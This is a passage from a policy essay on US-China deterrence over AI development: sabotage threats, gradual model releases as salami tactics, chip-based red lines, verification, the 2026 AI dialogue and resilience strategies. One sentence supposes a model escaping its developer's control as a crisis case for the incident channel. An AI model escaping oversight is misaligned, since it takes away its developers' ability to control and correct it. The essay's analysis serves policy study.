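Disempowerment means that the Communist Party falls or that China stops being a great power. Multiplying the three numbers gives about 25%, which is better understood as the chance that sabotage or the threat of it slows AI by at least six months and that the United States also gives way. Delaney describes the 25% as the chance of the delay alone, but the second premise already includes a delay of that length, so the first two premises put that chance at 42%.

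Delaney's reasons for the third number include that the American public would likely prefer avoiding nuclear war to achieving dominance, and that China might offer to limit its own AI in return. But American hawks could treat backing down as weakness, and China has issued many "final warnings" that were followed by little action.

Gradual releases could affect the second premise or the third. The table shows what would happen if they halved the probability of one and left the other unchanged. The size of the reduction is invented, and in reality China's willingness to act would depend partly on how it expected Washington to respond.

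| Effect of gradual releases | China acts, US backs down | China acts, US carries on | China does not act |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Delaney's estimates) | 25% | 17% | 58% |
| Chinese officials lose the will to act | 13% | 8% | 79% |
| American officials stop believing the threat | 13% | 29% | 58% |

If the Chinese lose the will to carry out their threat, the chance that it restrains the United States falls by half, and so does the chance of a confrontation in which neither side gives way. If the Americans misread the Chinese instead, the threat is also half as likely to restrain the United States, but the chance of such a confrontation rises by almost three-quarters.

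Whether to welcome these changes depends on which outcome one prefers. Delaney compares three: a nuclear war that begins with sabotage, a long joint slowdown that China and the United States negotiate, and an American race to superintelligence that China does not stop. The value of a slowdown depends on how much the extra time would help researchers solve alignment, and on how good a future shared with China would be. The value of an American victory depends on how likely researchers are to solve alignment without that time.

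Suppose a slowdown raises the chance of solving alignment from 50% to 80%, and someone thinks a shared future is worth 0.8 of an American-led one. The slowdown is then worth 0.64 and the race 0.5. If nuclear war is worth nothing, a threat that will lead to either war or the slowdown is worth making as long as the chance of war is below about 22%. But if the chance of solving alignment without a slowdown is 70%, the race is worth 0.7 and the threat is a mistake even if it carries no risk of war.

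Someone who wants the slowdown should therefore worry about anything that makes China complacent, including gradual releases. A large, alarming release could even be useful. Delaney suggests such a person might try to make China more concerned about an American race, put data centers in remote places where sabotage would kill fewer people, and leave them vulnerable enough to cyberattack that China would not need missiles.

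Someone who prefers an American victory would want nearly the opposite: well-protected data centers, reassurance for China and a promise of severe retaliation for sabotage. That person would also welcome a Chinese government that had grown used to American releases. Someone who mainly fears nuclear war might agree, but only if the Chinese government were actually calm about the releases.

### Lines on chips and computing power

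Those who want to restore the threat could adopt a proposal by Abecassis of MIRI to move the red line to an earlier stage, such as making advanced chips or concentrating large amounts of computing power in data centers. This kind of line suits gradual releases because officials can count chips as they accumulate, but may still disagree about how far AI has advanced after twenty product launches. China could also ignore the launches and judge American progress by the hardware.

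Abecassis accepts that this would delay some of the benefits of AI, because it would hold back advanced systems in general, including harmless ones. It may also be late to draw such a line, because the United States has already built enormous data centers. A cautious limit might require it to shut some of them down, which is compellence and harder to achieve than deterrence.

Better software would also weaken a fixed limit. If researchers learn each year to do twice as much with the same chips, then after three years a limit of 100 units would allow what would have taken 800 units at the start. The two governments would have to keep lowering the limit and would probably argue each time. A developer could also split a training run across many smaller sites to keep each site below a limit on concentration.

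### Measuring the whole series

A government could instead limit the total change since some fixed starting point. If it objects only to models that are more than two points better than the one before, a developer that improves by one point at a time never triggers an objection. If it objects to any model more than ten points above the starting model, the same developer exceeds the limit on its eleventh step.

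Amodei's proposed waiting period could have the same gap, because it would apply only to a significantly more capable model. A company might release a series of small updates and say that none was significant. Comparing each update with the last model that went through the wait would close the gap.

A limit on total gains requires a scale on which small gains add up to something meaningful, and such a scale is hard to find. In 2026, one test showed a large jump between two OpenAI models, while an index of many tests showed almost no change. The government also still has to act when a developer reaches the limit. If it resets the baseline instead, it has only allowed the developer to advance in larger steps.

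Chinese officials could hold reviews at fixed dates to decide whether to act, even if American companies had released nothing since the last one. Every six months, for example, they could compare the best American AI with what existed when the reviews began, and ask whether they would have accepted the whole change at once. Written records from earlier reviews would help officials who had grown used to the technology see how much had changed.

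But AI can advance a lot in six months, especially once it speeds up its own development. Reviewing progress carefully and then doing nothing is also risky. If Washington learned that Beijing had reviewed American progress five times and accepted it each time, it would have better evidence of Chinese tolerance than if Beijing had said nothing. Beijing could keep the reviews secret, but then they would do little to make its threat more believable.

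### Small responses to small steps

In the earlier example of salami tactics, the rival lost 1 unit of influence with each step and would have lost 5 by retaliating, so it never retaliated. If it could reverse a step by losing only half a unit, responding would be worthwhile every time. A ladder of escalation with low rungs is attractive because it could offer such responses. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to signal in advance which developments would bring more severe sabotage, and Delaney thinks that climbing the ladder slowly could convince Washington that China was not bluffing this time.

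Minor responses rarely reverse an advance, though. Abecassis points out that developers monitor training closely and can restore a version saved before the sabotage. Even Stuxnet, a computer worm that destroyed Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the machines it could have reached. Minor sabotage would therefore serve mainly as a message. A public protest or a trade restriction could send much the same message with less risk of war, but it would be weaker evidence of a willingness to attack.

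Gradually escalating sabotage is also a kind of salami tactic. Each act may be too small to justify American retaliation, so China could do increasing damage while the United States waited for an act serious enough to risk a crisis over. If the United States then decided that the whole series was intolerable, its response might take Beijing by surprise.

### Leaving the limit vague

A state could also refuse to say where its limit is, so that a developer cannot safely go right up to it. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this to law, where vague words such as "reasonable" still constrain people. They consider tax law, which avoids such words, particularly fragile.

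The comparison leaves out the courts, whose steady rulings teach people what "reasonable" means. No state is known to have enforced a limit on a rival's AI, so each release that passes without a response suggests that the limit is further away or does not exist. Vagueness may preserve a threat that people already believe, but it is unlikely to restore one they have come to doubt. Hendrycks and Khoja would combine vagueness with detailed talks in which states explain how they would react to specific developments, and over time those talks would make the limit less vague.

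### Inspection and verification

Inspectors could look at what companies have built as well as what they have released. Hendrycks and Khoja mention systems that verify where chips are and data center inspections that use AI. With enough access, a rival would no longer have to guess at the gap between a company's internal and public models. Delaney considers verification essential to a lasting slowdown, because a state that cannot tell whether its rival is complying has a reason to cheat first. Research on verification is one of the few measures Delaney recommends regardless of which outcome one prefers.

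It is harder to see how inspectors would get in, because demanding inspections by threatening sabotage is circular. Abecassis considers whether a state could avoid this by threatening other targets, perhaps ones unrelated to AI, until its rival agrees to inspections, but calls this unprecedented and expects states to resist it as blackmail. A state would also have to examine very carefully any information it got this way.

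Inspectors who counted chips might still miss a better algorithm, the problem Arnold raised in AI Frontiers. Some contributors to the collection by Kreps and colleagues think traditional arms control is a poor fit for AGI. They suggest new arrangements such as an "AI cartel" that would distinguish military from civilian uses, which may be difficult when the same model can attack software and fill in tax forms. Even with perfect inspection, a government would learn only how far its rival had come, and would still have to decide how much progress to tolerate.

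### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

The US and Chinese governments have started to talk about AI, but nothing they have announced limits its development. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the two leaders agreed to a dialogue between their governments during President Trump's visit to China in May. Officials discussed AI again during trade consultations in September, and Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described those talks as candid and constructive.

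Both governments published their firmest commitments after Xi's visit to Washington later that month. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two versions, which are almost identical. They establish a communication channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange in or by November. The American text uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for the technology as a whole, where the Chinese text uses "AI". ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

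Some have compared the incident channel to the Cold War hotline, but Berkowitz points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has since said that each side should be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its own models. In mid-November, officials had still not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

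The evidence for what Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen on 19 November is weaker, because it comes from an official's spoken account. Bessent told CNBC the next day that both leaders thought humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that neither side should launch a major military operation without a human taking part (Reuters report in AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). A week later, neither government had explained how the agreement would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

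Even a binding version would restrict how armies use AI without limiting how capable it becomes, so a state could gain a decisive advantage while a human approved every strike. Bessent also said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, so he evidently saw no conflict between the agreement and the race.

The incident channel would also do little about a gradual series of releases, because an ordinary product launch is not an incident. It may be most useful in a crisis. If a model escaped its developer's control, the two governments could discuss it before either assumed an attack. A state that had sabotaged a project could also use the channel to explain which advance had prompted the sabotage, though it would have to admit responsibility.

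The dialogue is a more natural place to discuss cumulative progress, because it covers AI risks in general and could meet regularly. Analysts at Fudan University cite a Reuters report that trade negotiators were the main coordinators of the AI agenda after the May summit. The analysts expected the talks to lean toward trade questions such as export controls. Trade teams meet often and know each other, but they may not be the right people to discuss when one country would sabotage another's laboratory. Trump and Xi have another chance to widen the agenda in mid-December, when they are due to meet at the G20 summit in Miami.

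### Doing without the threat

Mazarr proposes that each government formally promise not to attack the other's AI projects. A promise of restraint from a frightened state is no easier to enforce than one from a dominant state, and he admits that the two countries trust each other too little for promises to be enough. He therefore also recommends better intelligence, continued investment in AI so that the United States does not fall far behind, and above all resilience, which includes protecting power grids, dispersing data centers and keeping the ability to retaliate.

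Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also emphasise resilience. Under their strategy, the United States would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop defences against an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons, so that it could avoid disaster however the technology develops. The strategy does not aim to win the race to AGI or to slow it. They draw on the developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry.

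This approach works fairly well against gradual advances because nobody has to identify the moment when they become intolerable. A government can answer each improvement in its rival's hacking ability by improving its own defences, without threatening anyone. But it has to keep up, and a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might not be able to afford the necessary defences.

Resilience also conflicts with MAIM. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid hardening AI projects in ways that a rival could see as a drastic escalation, because rivals can't deter a project they can't sabotage. Mazarr wants projects dispersed and hardened so that nobody is tempted to strike first. The most dangerous time could be while projects are being dispersed and hardened, when a rival can still attack but knows it soon won't be able to. Protecting hospitals and power grids should cause less alarm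 than burying data centers, because it shields a bid for dominance less directly.

### What developers could do

A developer could tell foreign governments in advance when a release would differ in kind from earlier ones. China would then have less reason to treat a model that could run a laboratory on its own as just another coding assistant. It could object before the launch, and the United States would have to consider a specific objection instead of guessing what China's silence meant.

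The developer would need some idea of what counts as a difference in kind. As a starting point, an OpenAI paper on AI and international stability lists faster scientific discovery and better planning in complex strategic competition among the AI capabilities that matter most to statecraft. A notice could report a large advance in either and compare the new model with one from several years earlier, so that officials could see the total change as well as the latest step.

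Companies often do not know what a new model can do until they finish it, so some notices would come late and others would be false alarms. A company that wants attention for its products might describe every launch as a turning point, and foreign officials would soon ignore the notices. Sending notices only through governments, perhaps using the new incident channel, could discourage such exaggeration, but it would let the US government decide what to tell Chinese officials.

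An early warning could also do harm. Chinese intelligence would learn from it which model to steal or sabotage, and when. American officials who want to preserve their country's lead would probably object, and Congress might ask why a company was briefing a rival. A warning with too little detail to help a thief might also fail to convince a sceptical government that the model was really different.

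A notice tied to a public launch would also miss the most important advance if it happened inside the company. To be useful in that case, the notice would have to come when the company first used the model for its own research. That would perhaps be months before any launch, when the company had the strongest reasons for secrecy.
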